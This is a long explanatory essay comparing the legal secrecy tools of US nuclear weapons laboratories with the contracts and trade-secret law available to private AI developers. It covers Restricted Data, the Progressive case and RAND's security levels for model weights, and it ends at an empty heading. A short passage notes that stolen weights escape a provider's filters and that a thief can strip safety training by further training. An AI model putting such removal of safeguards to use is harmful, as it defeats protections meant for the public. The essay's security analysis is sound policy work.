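# Legal and institutional powers behind weapons-laboratory secrecy that private AI developers lack

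## What weapons laboratories and AI developers each try to keep secret

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three federal laboratories. It protects the contents of their computers with state powers: a secrecy statute, federal security clearances, government-owned sites, counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spying) and criminal penalties. Frontier developers, the private companies that train the most capable AI models, want to keep their models from the same foreign intelligence services. They can use contracts, trade-secret law and their own security staff. Some of the state's powers have a close private equivalent, and others have none. Companies can buy the same locks and cameras, so the difference is mostly legal.

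### The laboratories and their classified computers

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, opened in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory, partly so that the two would compete and check each other's work. They design the nuclear explosive inside every US warhead. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, engineers most of what surrounds the explosive, such as the arming and firing systems. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within it, oversees the work.

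Computers became central to that work after September 1992, when the United States carried out the last explosive test of its Cold War program. Designers could no longer resolve doubts about an aging warhead by detonating one, so they turned to simulation. Their design codes are programs that calculate, step by step, how a warhead behaves from the firing of its conventional explosive to the release of nuclear energy. Physicists correct the codes against test data, the instrument readings from more than a thousand US detonations. The corrected codes produce simulation results, such as the predicted yield of a warhead with an aged component or a material changed in manufacturing. A foreign weapons program that obtained the codes, test data and simulation results would save years of experiments and learn where American warheads are weak.

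Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer that can perform more than 1.7 quintillion calculations a second, exists mainly to run such simulations. The laboratories keep their classified computers on networks with no link to the public internet, and few people outside the government and its contractors have a reason to use those computers.

### What a frontier developer holds

An AI developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The files can run to terabytes, but copying one is trivial for a person with unrestricted access, as AI Frontiers noted in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

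A stolen copy of a model's weights also escapes many of the owner's safeguards. Anthropic offers its model Claude Fable 5 for general use and restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited organizations, yet the two have identical weights, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 differs in having a wider set of filters around the model, which block dangerous requests. A thief would get the weights without the filters. Safety training inside the weights would not help much either, because a thief can remove it with further training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

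AI developers' secrets also include training methods, the techniques and design know-how that let one company get a better model than another from the same chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes them as spread across source code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. Thiergart considers them harder to protect than weights, since a secret method may be only a couple of lines of code. A company can keep weights behind a slow, monitored connection, but this doesn't stop an engineer from sharing a method from memory.

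Developers also have models that nobody outside the company can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed "Model 2" in August 2026 and had no plans to release it. The company added that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, so it was less sure of the risks than before. A rival can pay for access to a released model and train a cheaper one on its answers, a practice called distillation. Rivals cannot do this with an unreleased model, which makes stealing it more attractive.

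### Why people compare the two

Politicians and technologists have called for a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers reported that some experts believe advanced models could soon rival nuclear weapons in strategic importance. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as its own national security responsibility instead of leaving it to business judgment.

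A foreign intelligence service that would spend years getting into Livermore has reason to spend years getting into an AI company. But the two targets differ in other ways, some of which put the companies at a disadvantage. A country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and factories to shape it, while a country that steals a model's weights needs only enough suitable chips. Protecting AI therefore depends more on secrecy than protecting bombs does, because control of nuclear material provides a further barrier.

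AI companies also earn their money by putting their models online, which no weapons laboratory does with its design codes. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's research on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to put an AI system online and be certain that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including its weights.

### Security Level 5 and the present state of defenses

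RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and sets out the five security levels usually used to judge a developer's defenses. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 should stop organized cybercriminals, and Levels 4 and 5 are meant to counter attackers who work for states.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, defines it as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. Such an operation has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to complete its work. It can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. Its hackers can probe the network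 while its recruiters approach employees, its logistics staff tamper with hardware on the way to the data center, and its technicians study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

The draft's list of critical assets includes model weights, research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use for distillation. Its main case is a company close to automating AI research, whose model may be worth more for the research it does internally than for what customers pay.

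Some of the defenses resemble those of a weapons laboratory. The network has no outside connections, and the weights sit in still more isolated enclaves with a physical cap on how fast data can leave. The cap works because the file is so large. At one megabit per second, for example, two terabytes would take about six months to copy out. Nevo stressed that most work at a developer requires no direct access to the weights of the full frontier model, so SL5 need not cover everyone, and the harshest rules would apply only to small groups.

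No frontier developer is near this level. According to Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 on assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The exact rating deserves some caution because it came from two people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

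Anthropic had conceded the broader finding in August, so it does not depend on those sources. In its risk report, the company said that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could provide that level of protection. The company does have serious controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its key operations on isolated systems, mainly to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity, and that it had not focused on physical security to match the isolation.

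Progress since 2025 looks slow. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of Level 4. Teams far smaller than the one in the SL5 threat model can still break in. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. The task force behind the draft standard wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's parent organization says that automated AI research will probably arrive first on the present path.

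### Two ways of making information secret

At the weapons laboratories the law does part of the protecting, and it does so through two separate systems.

Most US government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them as national security information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, an authorized official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The official assigns one of three levels (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Model weights that a company trained with its own money, on its own or rented machines, do not on their face meet that condition, however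 dangerous the model may be.

The Atomic Energy Act makes some information secret from the moment it exists, without an official deciding to classify it. This category, called Restricted Data, covers information about nuclear weapons, special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material for energy. If a code at Livermore produces a new result about a warhead, the result is secret before anyone has read it, and officials have to act only to release it. A president can change the executive order that governs most other classified information, but only Congress can amend the Act.

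The Act grew out of the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Wartime Los Alamos did not appear on maps, its scientists lived in government housing, and the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world. These controls rested on military command and the emergency of a war that ended in August 1945. Congress spent much of the following year arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and news in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for strict secrecy. The law that President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946 gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission a near-monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made it, and it created Restricted Data. In 1954, some months after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, Congress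 replaced the 1946 law with a new Act that kept the secrecy rule but loosened the monopoly, letting private companies build and run reactors under license and receive some Restricted Data under permit. DOE took over the weapons program in 1977.

### Four ways a company might obtain a power

For any power behind the laboratories' secrecy, there are four ways in which a private developer might come to have it or benefit from it:

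- The company can get it by contract. An employee who agrees to searches of a work laptop as a condition of the job has given the employer that power, and no official had to approve.
- It needs a designation, a formal government act that brings information, a person, a company or a site under an existing federal regime. A company can ask for some designations but cannot grant itself one.
- It needs government ownership, because the power comes with the state's title to the place, the equipment or the information. The company would have to hand something over, or move the work onto federal property.
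- It needs a new statute, because no existing law reaches AI models in the required way and only Congress can supply one.

A single practice can fall under more than one of these categories. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, replacing "classified information" with "SL5-protected information" and letting a company's own security chief certify the room. The walls can be as thick as the government's, but the certificate has no force outside the company. The draft also leaves open whether a developer will need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority to vet staff.

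Contracts and statutes differ most in whom they bind. Suppose an engineer who signed a confidentiality agreement gives a secret training method to a friend, who passes it to a broker. The company can sue the engineer for breach of contract, but the friend and the broker signed nothing. The company can sue them under trade-secret statutes if they knew or had reason to know that the information was stolen, but it must first show that the method was a trade secret and that it took reasonable measures to protect it. A warhead design passed along the same way would remain Restricted Data no matter who held it or what they had signed.

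A foreign intelligence officer working from abroad will obey neither the contract nor the statute. The statute helps against that officer mainly by empowering federal investigators and prosecutors to pursue the people it can reach inside the United States, such as the recruited employee and the go-between.

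## Restricted Data: information made secret by statute

### How the rule works

Section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject alone, regardless of who produced the data, where, or with whose money. According to the Department of Energy's online definition, *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program before DOE, held that a private citizen working at home could create Restricted Data, according to an official history in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). People call this the "born classified" or "born secret" doctrine,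 though neither phrase is in the Act.

The first draft of the 1946 law, from December 1945, tried to separate basic science, which anyone could publish, from technical know-how, which the Commission could restrict. The Senate committee found the distinction unworkable and dropped it. Secretary of War Robert Patterson had also told the committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had developed. The committee decided instead to make the whole subject secret and let officials release parts of it.

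Section 142 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 2162) sets out how data can leave the Restricted Data category. DOE can declassify data if it determines that publication would pose no undue risk to the common defense and security. If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, DOE and the Department of Defense must agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such data out of the category without making them public, and protect them as ordinary defense information. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence have a similar power over information on other countries' nuclear programs. Since 2013, DOE has been able to return transferred weapon-design information to the category if the Department of Defense agrees. Section 142 does not remove data from the category because they have leaked, so a warhead design published in a newspaper is still Restricted Data.

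DOE's detailed rules are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under these rules, basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is presumed unclassified, and detailed weapon designs are presumed classified. Reviewers then use guides that list individual topics. The rules also cover Restricted Data generated privately, so DOE regards its power over such work as settled.

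Section 232 of the Act (42 U.S.C. 2280) lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure if DOE judges that someone is about to violate the Act. The usual violation is communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, a crime punishable by imprisonment.

The law has gaps. DOE witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that it did not punish mere possession of Restricted Data. DOE also could not require private researchers who had never had access to such data to submit their work for review. But anyone who invents a way to enrich uranium must either file a patent application, which DOE can then inspect, or describe the invention to DOE within six months.

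### Reach into private research

The Commission spent two decades avoiding a test of its power over private work. In 1947 the Attorney General advised that Congress had probably meant the Act to cover such work, but suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. Congress never added them. Through the 1950s, companies that wanted nuclear data had to sign a contract or accept a permit, and both brought them under the Commission's security rules, so all Restricted Data arose under its control.

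Under that arrangement, a company that used only its own research did not need a permit. This became a problem in 1960, when several American companies took an interest in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it and might fit in small, easily hidden plants. In 1961 the Commission extended its permit terms to centrifuge work, whether or not a company wanted government data. Its staff then drafted a broader regulation, Part 26, under which anyone would need permission to share privately generated Restricted Data.

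Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 1965 that control over private data would be a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to authorize it explicitly. The New York City Bar Association argued in 1967 that Congress had never considered the matter, because important private research began only after it passed the 1954 Act. The association also thought the regulation would violate constitutional protections of free speech and due process. The Justice Department eventually accepted a version of the regulation without criminal sanctions, but the commissioners remained unconvinced and shelved it in January 1969.

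Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan research group, consulted the Commission about its plan to produce fusion by heating small pellets of fuel with powerful lasers. The same physics had potential uses in hydrogen bomb design, so KMS was producing information that the Commission considered secret from birth. Without Part 26, the Commission went back to negotiating contracts in which no money changed hands and the company accepted the secrecy rules.

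A patent application by the KMS physicist Keith Brueckner shows how this could delay an inventor for years. He applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets. The government imposed a secrecy order that October and lifted it four years later. The Patent Office then rejected his claims because it considered the pellets useful only in an atomic weapon. A federal court reversed the rejection in June 1980 because the pellets had other uses.

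The best-known later case is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems developed. In 2001 DOE determined that some of the company's privately generated information was Restricted Data. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first called this the only time the government had used the Act in this way. It published a correction after DOE's classification director, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology like atomic vapor laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to sort uranium atoms in a vapor. A former director, Bryan Siebert, remembered that DOE's predecessors had also considered some of the KMS work classified.

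Both men were speaking from memory, so the true number of cases is uncertain. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 public notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to notify the Commission once a process had been demonstrated. All three known cases concern enrichment or fusion, which are close to the core of the definition. None is an example of the government extending the category to a technology whose only link to nuclear weapons is that it might be equally dangerous.

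### United States v. Progressive

KMS had approached the Commission on its own initiative, but *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to cooperate with the government. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had read open literature and interviewed scientists, and the government did not argue that he had stolen or been given classified material.

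The magazine sent DOE a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. DOE officials found Restricted Data in the article and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors declined and said they would publish unless a court stopped them. The Justice Department sued under section 232, and District Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. Warren (1979) acknowledged in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that few things except grave national security concerns can overcome that presumption, but he concluded in several steps that the case before him did.

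Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available. Some facts had appeared in scattered places, but Morland had used skill to select and combine the relevant ones. Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base, but that it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build one sooner.

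The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that those papers were historical and mainly embarrassing. More importantly, a specific statute now supported the government's case. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 a government could suppress. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine was a mistake that could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone.

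Warren's reasoning has weak points. The Act forbids communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data but does not mention publishing it, and legal scholars found nothing in the legislative history to show whether Congress had meant to include publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White had left room for a prior restraint if Congress authorized it in express and suitably limited terms. The magazine argued that the Act was neither express nor limited. Warren also had to find that the editors had reason to believe that the data would cause harm. Zhang and Henderson observe in *AI “Born Secret”?* that he seemed to take this for granted once he had decided that the information was dangerous. His comparison of mistakes also favors the government whenever the alleged catastrophe is large enough, however unlikely one article is to cause it.

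No higher court ruled on any of this. While the appeal was pending, a California computer programmer named Charles Hansen sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley on September 15. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the known recipients, printed the letter. The Justice Department abandoned both cases on September 17, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

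The magazine published Morland's article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion is still precedent for decisions about classification. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a preliminary ruling by one district judge does not bind them. Warren never directly decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional when the author has no tie to the government. It is also unclear how widely a fact must circulate before the government loses the power to suppress it, and whether the Act is specific enough to support a prior restraint.

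The injunction lasted almost six months and then failed because the information came out elsewhere. To obtain it, the government had needed the Secretary of Defense to state in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, how the weapon works. Several scientists at the government's laboratories called this a serious breach of security. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked DOE's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the department relied mainly on the threat of the law rather than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true." The magazine paid about $250,000 in legal expenses, and the government prosecuted nobody.

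### Whether model weights could be Restricted Data

Model weights are data, so they can be Restricted Data if they concern one of the three nuclear subjects. Whether they do depends on what the model was trained on.

A weapons design code like those Livermore runs is clearly Restricted Data from the day a physicist writes it, even though it contains no learned weights, because its equations and corrections describe how a warhead behaves. A general program for simulating fluids or heat is different, even if a weapons laboratory uses it, because it doesn't describe a warhead until someone adds the materials, dimensions and corrections.

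A company might train a general model on public text without ever having access to Restricted Data, and almost nothing in the weights would concern bombs. But Morland's sources were also public, and Warren thought the danger came from putting scattered facts together. Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, argue on this basis that if weights contain nuclear weapons information that the public can retrieve, the weights may have been secret from the moment the model learned it. Perhaps only the part of the weights that holds the information would be secret. They treat a closed model differently because its developer can block dangerous answers, so perhaps only its outputs would qualify.

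The distinction between open and closed models makes sense for the crime of communicating Restricted Data, since a developer that blocks an answer has not communicated it. The distinction fits the definition of Restricted Data less well, because Section 11(y) has no exception for data that are hard to reach, and someone who stole the weights would bypass the filters.

Zhang and Henderson also see a high chance of liability for a model that outputs nuclear secrets synthesized from public sources. Their estimate seems too confident, because it depends heavily on one preliminary ruling. An older espionage case, which the magazine cited, weighs against liability. In 1945 an appeals court set aside the conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, because his sources were lawfully open to anyone. The government would also have to prove that the model's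 answers were correct and not just plausible, and proving this in open court would confirm the secret, as it did in 1979.

The third example is a model that a laboratory has fine-tuned, or trained further, on documents containing Restricted Data. The case for keeping this model secret is strong because models can reproduce parts of the text they learn from. Nobody can reliably identify which weights hold a given fact and certify that the rest contain no secret information, so a prudent laboratory would treat the entire file as secret. The secrecy would apply only to the fine-tuned copy, and the legal status of the developer's original weights, which were never exposed to the documents, would not change.

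The Restricted Data category offers a frontier developer little of what it wants, because it protects the nuclear information in a model and the company wants to protect the model's general ability. A model with all its nuclear knowledge removed could be just as valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Coverage would also prevent engineers without a clearance from working on the weights, since the Act requires federal background investigations of people with access to Restricted Data in the government's program. Fygi told the House Committee on Government Operations that, as DOE read the Act, nobody could have a private proprietary interest in weapon-design information. A company whose weights fell into that class might therefore lose part of its claim to own them.

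### Executive Order 13526 and the Invention Secrecy Act

The other classification system, which rests on the president's executive orders to the executive branch, offers even less to a privately funded company. When President Truman extended classification to civilian agencies in 1951, he cited no particular statute and relied on implied powers, such as the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. These powers let a president decide how officials and contractors handle the government's information, but they do not obviously extend to a private citizen's own notes.

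President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the work incorporated or revealed classified information to which its developer had earlier been given access. Executive Order 13526 limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produces, and it defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency therefore cannot gain control of a company's model weights by declaring that they matter to national security.

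An agreement between a company and the government can make the company's model eligible for classification. If an agency hires a developer to build a model, the model is information produced for the government, and an official can classify it if disclosure would cause the required damage to national security. The same could happen if the government bought the rights to an existing model. An ordinary subscription would not be enough, because a subscriber does not own or control the weights.

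The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private ideas only through the patent system. The Patent Office shows applications to defense agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Agencies can renew the order each year. This standard is looser than the one for classification because an agency head's opinion is enough. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

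About 3,500 secrecy orders were in force at that time. DOE had sponsored the renewal of 1,117 of them in the previous year, and 76 of those covered privately owned patent applications. Officials could remember only one order in 14 years that DOE or its predecessors had requested for a private invention that contained no Restricted Data. Inventors have a right to compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called that right more illusory than real. The Defense Department had received 29 compensation claims since 1945, while its patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders.

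In theory, an agency could impose secrecy on a new training method without owning it or showing any connection to nuclear weapons. But this Act gives agencies power only over inventors who apply for a patent, and companies that keep their best methods as trade secrets have no reason to apply. People also don't usually try to patent a file of learned numbers.

### Proposals to classify AI research by statute

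No existing law makes AI research secret in its own right, so some people have proposed one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme in which Congress would authorize agencies to classify AI research, including research done outside government. Publishing classified research would bring consequences similar to those for disclosing other classified information. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors and valuable ones from rival countries. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as the model, although in the version they describe, an official would still have to classify the research.

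They believe Congress would have to pass a new statute. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Commission's experience with Part 26 supports their view, because it could not persuade its own commissioners that private research was covered even though its statute referred to "all data."

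A new statute would answer Barrett's objection but not the constitutional one. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic research on AI, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order against publishing a paper would then be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Justice William Brennan wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that surmise or conjecture about harm could never be enough. A claim that a training method will contribute to a dangerous model, which somebody will later misuse or lose control of, depends on several uncertain steps.

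Supporters can reply that Warren also accepted an indirect harm. Morland's article would not have caused an explosion, and a country that read it would still have needed years of work and a large industry to build the weapon. Warren thought that gaining time was valuable, and a lead of even a few months could matter in AI. He also cited a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day create the same conflict between safety and public debate. But he was dealing with a weapon whose effects everybody knew, and he had sworn statements from cabinet secretaries and the eminent physicist Hans Bethe. Experts on AI disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and how likely it is. A court would probably find the evidence about AI much weaker, unless the research had an obvious and immediate destructive use.

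Defining the secret subject would be difficult too. In 1948 the Commission opened up most basic research by setting a boundary around fission, weapons and the heaviest elements. AI has no comparable boundary, since a training method is mostly mathematics and code, and the same technique can improve both a medical model and a hacking model. A broad definition would cover much of ordinary computer science and could be challenged as vague. When the Commission's lawyers tried more precise definitions for Part 26 in 1967, colleagues complained that Restricted Data would escape through loopholes.

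Secrecy also hinders research. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, told Congress in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" except in specific categories such as weapons. Others complained that secrecy kept universities out of reactor research and left a favored few to produce all the new ideas. Secrecy can even alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that well-known American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

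Mark and Scher think the government could more easily restrict the release of models than the publication of research. Under a licensing system, a developer would need a license before releasing weights or selling access, and could contest a refusal through set procedures. They think courts would be more likely to tolerate such a system, even if judges treat models as speech.

Mark and Scher argue, in part, that weights have less First Amendment protection than algorithms. Engineers write training algorithms in languages that other people can read, and they discuss and teach them. Weights are trillions of learned numbers that nobody discusses one at a time, and they serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher cite *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed an arms-export license to publish an encryption program. An appeals court treated his source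 code, the version that programmers read, as protected speech. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version that only a machine reads, which they say the court refused to protect.

The claim is open to dispute. The court in *Bernstein* expressed no opinion on object code, and Mark and Scher concede that the decision is not binding. They also report the opposing view that a language model's function is to produce expression, so nobody can separate its functional parts from its expressive ones. In two later cases, federal appeals courts held that code can be both functional and expressive, and that its function affects how far the government can regulate it. On that approach, weights might receive some protection, but Congress could still restrict their release because of what they do.

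The dispute matters mainly to companies and researchers who publish weights for anyone to download. The law would not silence a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. Training methods are a harder problem for Congress, because Thiergart considers them more difficult to protect than weights in practice and because the free speech argument is strongest for them. An engineer who explains a training method to a colleague is plainly speaking.

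## Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law: what a company can do alone

A frontier developer creates duties of secrecy through contracts with its staff, because no statute makes its information secret from the start. Trade-secret law extends some of those duties to outsiders who knowingly take or use the information.

### How a company builds secrecy

A new engineer usually signs a confidentiality agreement and an assignment of inventions. The first bars the engineer from disclosing the company's non-public information, or using it for anything except the job, during employment and afterwards. The second gives the company ownership of what the engineer invents at work. California lets employees keep inventions made on their own time without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business. An AI researcher's weekend idea about training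 models would therefore usually belong to the company.

The company also sets need-to-know rules, which limit files, message channels and meetings to people whose work requires them. Fewer people can then leak a method, and if one of them does, the company can cite the rules in court as evidence that it tried to keep the method secret.

A company can sue over a stolen secret under state law or under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It has to prove four things:

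- The information was secret, meaning that competitors did not generally know it and could not easily work it out by legitimate means.
- The secrecy gave the information economic value. A method that gets a better model from the same chips clearly qualifies.
- The owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Courts look for signed agreements and access limits and do not demand perfection, so a developer at RAND's Level 3 would probably pass.
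- The defendant misappropriated it. This covers acquiring a secret by theft, bribery, hacking or breach of a duty, and also using or disclosing one while having reason to know that it came from such an act.

A court can then order people not to use or spread the secret. It can award damages for the owner's loss and the thief's gain, plus up to twice that amount again if the theft was willful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of a laptop or drive without warning its holder. The secret's owner must show that the holder would probably evade an ordinary order and hide or destroy the material, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days.

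Waymo's suit against Uber shows these remedies working fairly well. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, alleged in February 2017 that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. In May a judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep the engineer away from the disputed laser-sensor work. Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. But Uber was a large American company with assets, lawyers and a reason to obey the court. A foreign intelligence service has no such reason, and an individual engineer could not pay damages equal to the value of a frontier model.

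### Where trade-secret law stops

Someone who never signed an agreement and has no reason to suspect theft can lawfully use information they come across. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are also lawful under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

The exception for independent discovery matters a great deal in AI, because many research groups work on the same problems. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned through problems at length, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method for such models. OpenAI could not use trade-secret law against anyone who had found the same technique independently, whereas the Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for independent discovery.

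A rival that distills a model can argue that it is only reverse engineering a product on sale. The developer's terms of service may forbid this, but they bind only the customers who accepted them. The developer could respond by citing *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision about software that copied millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many quotes by machine might be improper, even though anyone could lawfully look up a single one. A developer could argue the same about millions of queries sent through fake accounts, though this would be a new use of the ruling.

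Publication can end trade-secret protection altogether, whereas a warhead design remains Restricted Data even after it is published. In December 1999 the film industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner and others over the online spread of a program that broke DVD encryption. By 2004 a California appeals court had refused a preliminary injunction against Bunner, because the program had spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret. The same could happen to model weights. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers, and people around the world downloaded them within days. A company can still sue the person who leaked the file, but it has no general right to get the secret back from everyone else.

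### Lifelong agreements and prepublication review

People with security clearances also sign a contract, the government's standard Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, which binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. The signer assigns to the United States any royalties or other payments from an unauthorized disclosure, and accepts that the government may ask a court to block such a disclosure. A private agreement can also run without an end date, but the government's form is backed by classification rules and criminal law that exist whether or not anyone signs.

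Some government employees must also submit their writing for prepublication review, in which officials remove classified material. The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without seeking that approval. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book revealed no classified information.

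The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against Snepp by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument. The majority reasoned that he had held a position of trust, and that an author may not see why a harmless-looking detail would endanger a source. It gave the government all his profits from the book. The majority thought ordinary damages would not have worked because the harm was hard to measure and proving it might reveal more secrets. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the agency had no legitimate interest in suppressing a book that contained no secrets.

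A company can require its current staff to submit papers for approval, and developers do. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). A company's position is weaker after an employee leaves. It could write a clause like Snepp's, but if a former employee's memoir contained no confidential information, the company would struggle to show any loss. The Court in *Snepp* relied heavily on the government's interest in protecting intelligence sources, so a company cannot count on the same remedy. California courts may also refuse to enforce an overly broad clause. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a man from working in his field.

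Companies have used contracts to restrict criticism, which the government cannot do through classification. The First Amendment lets prepublication reviewers delete classified facts but not mere criticism, and it doesn't restrain private employers. In 2024 OpenAI asked the departing researcher Daniel Kokotajlo to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he refused, the law gave him little help, and the company backed down after press coverage.

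Government review also has a history of abuse and confusion. DOE's rules require people with access to Restricted Data to obtain a review before publicly releasing documents on the subjects it covers. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, followed this procedure for a 2013 article that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. Reviewers cleared the article, but after a journal published it, officials decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory dismissed Doyle in July 2014 and described the dismissal as a layoff.

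### Limits on what a contract can forbid

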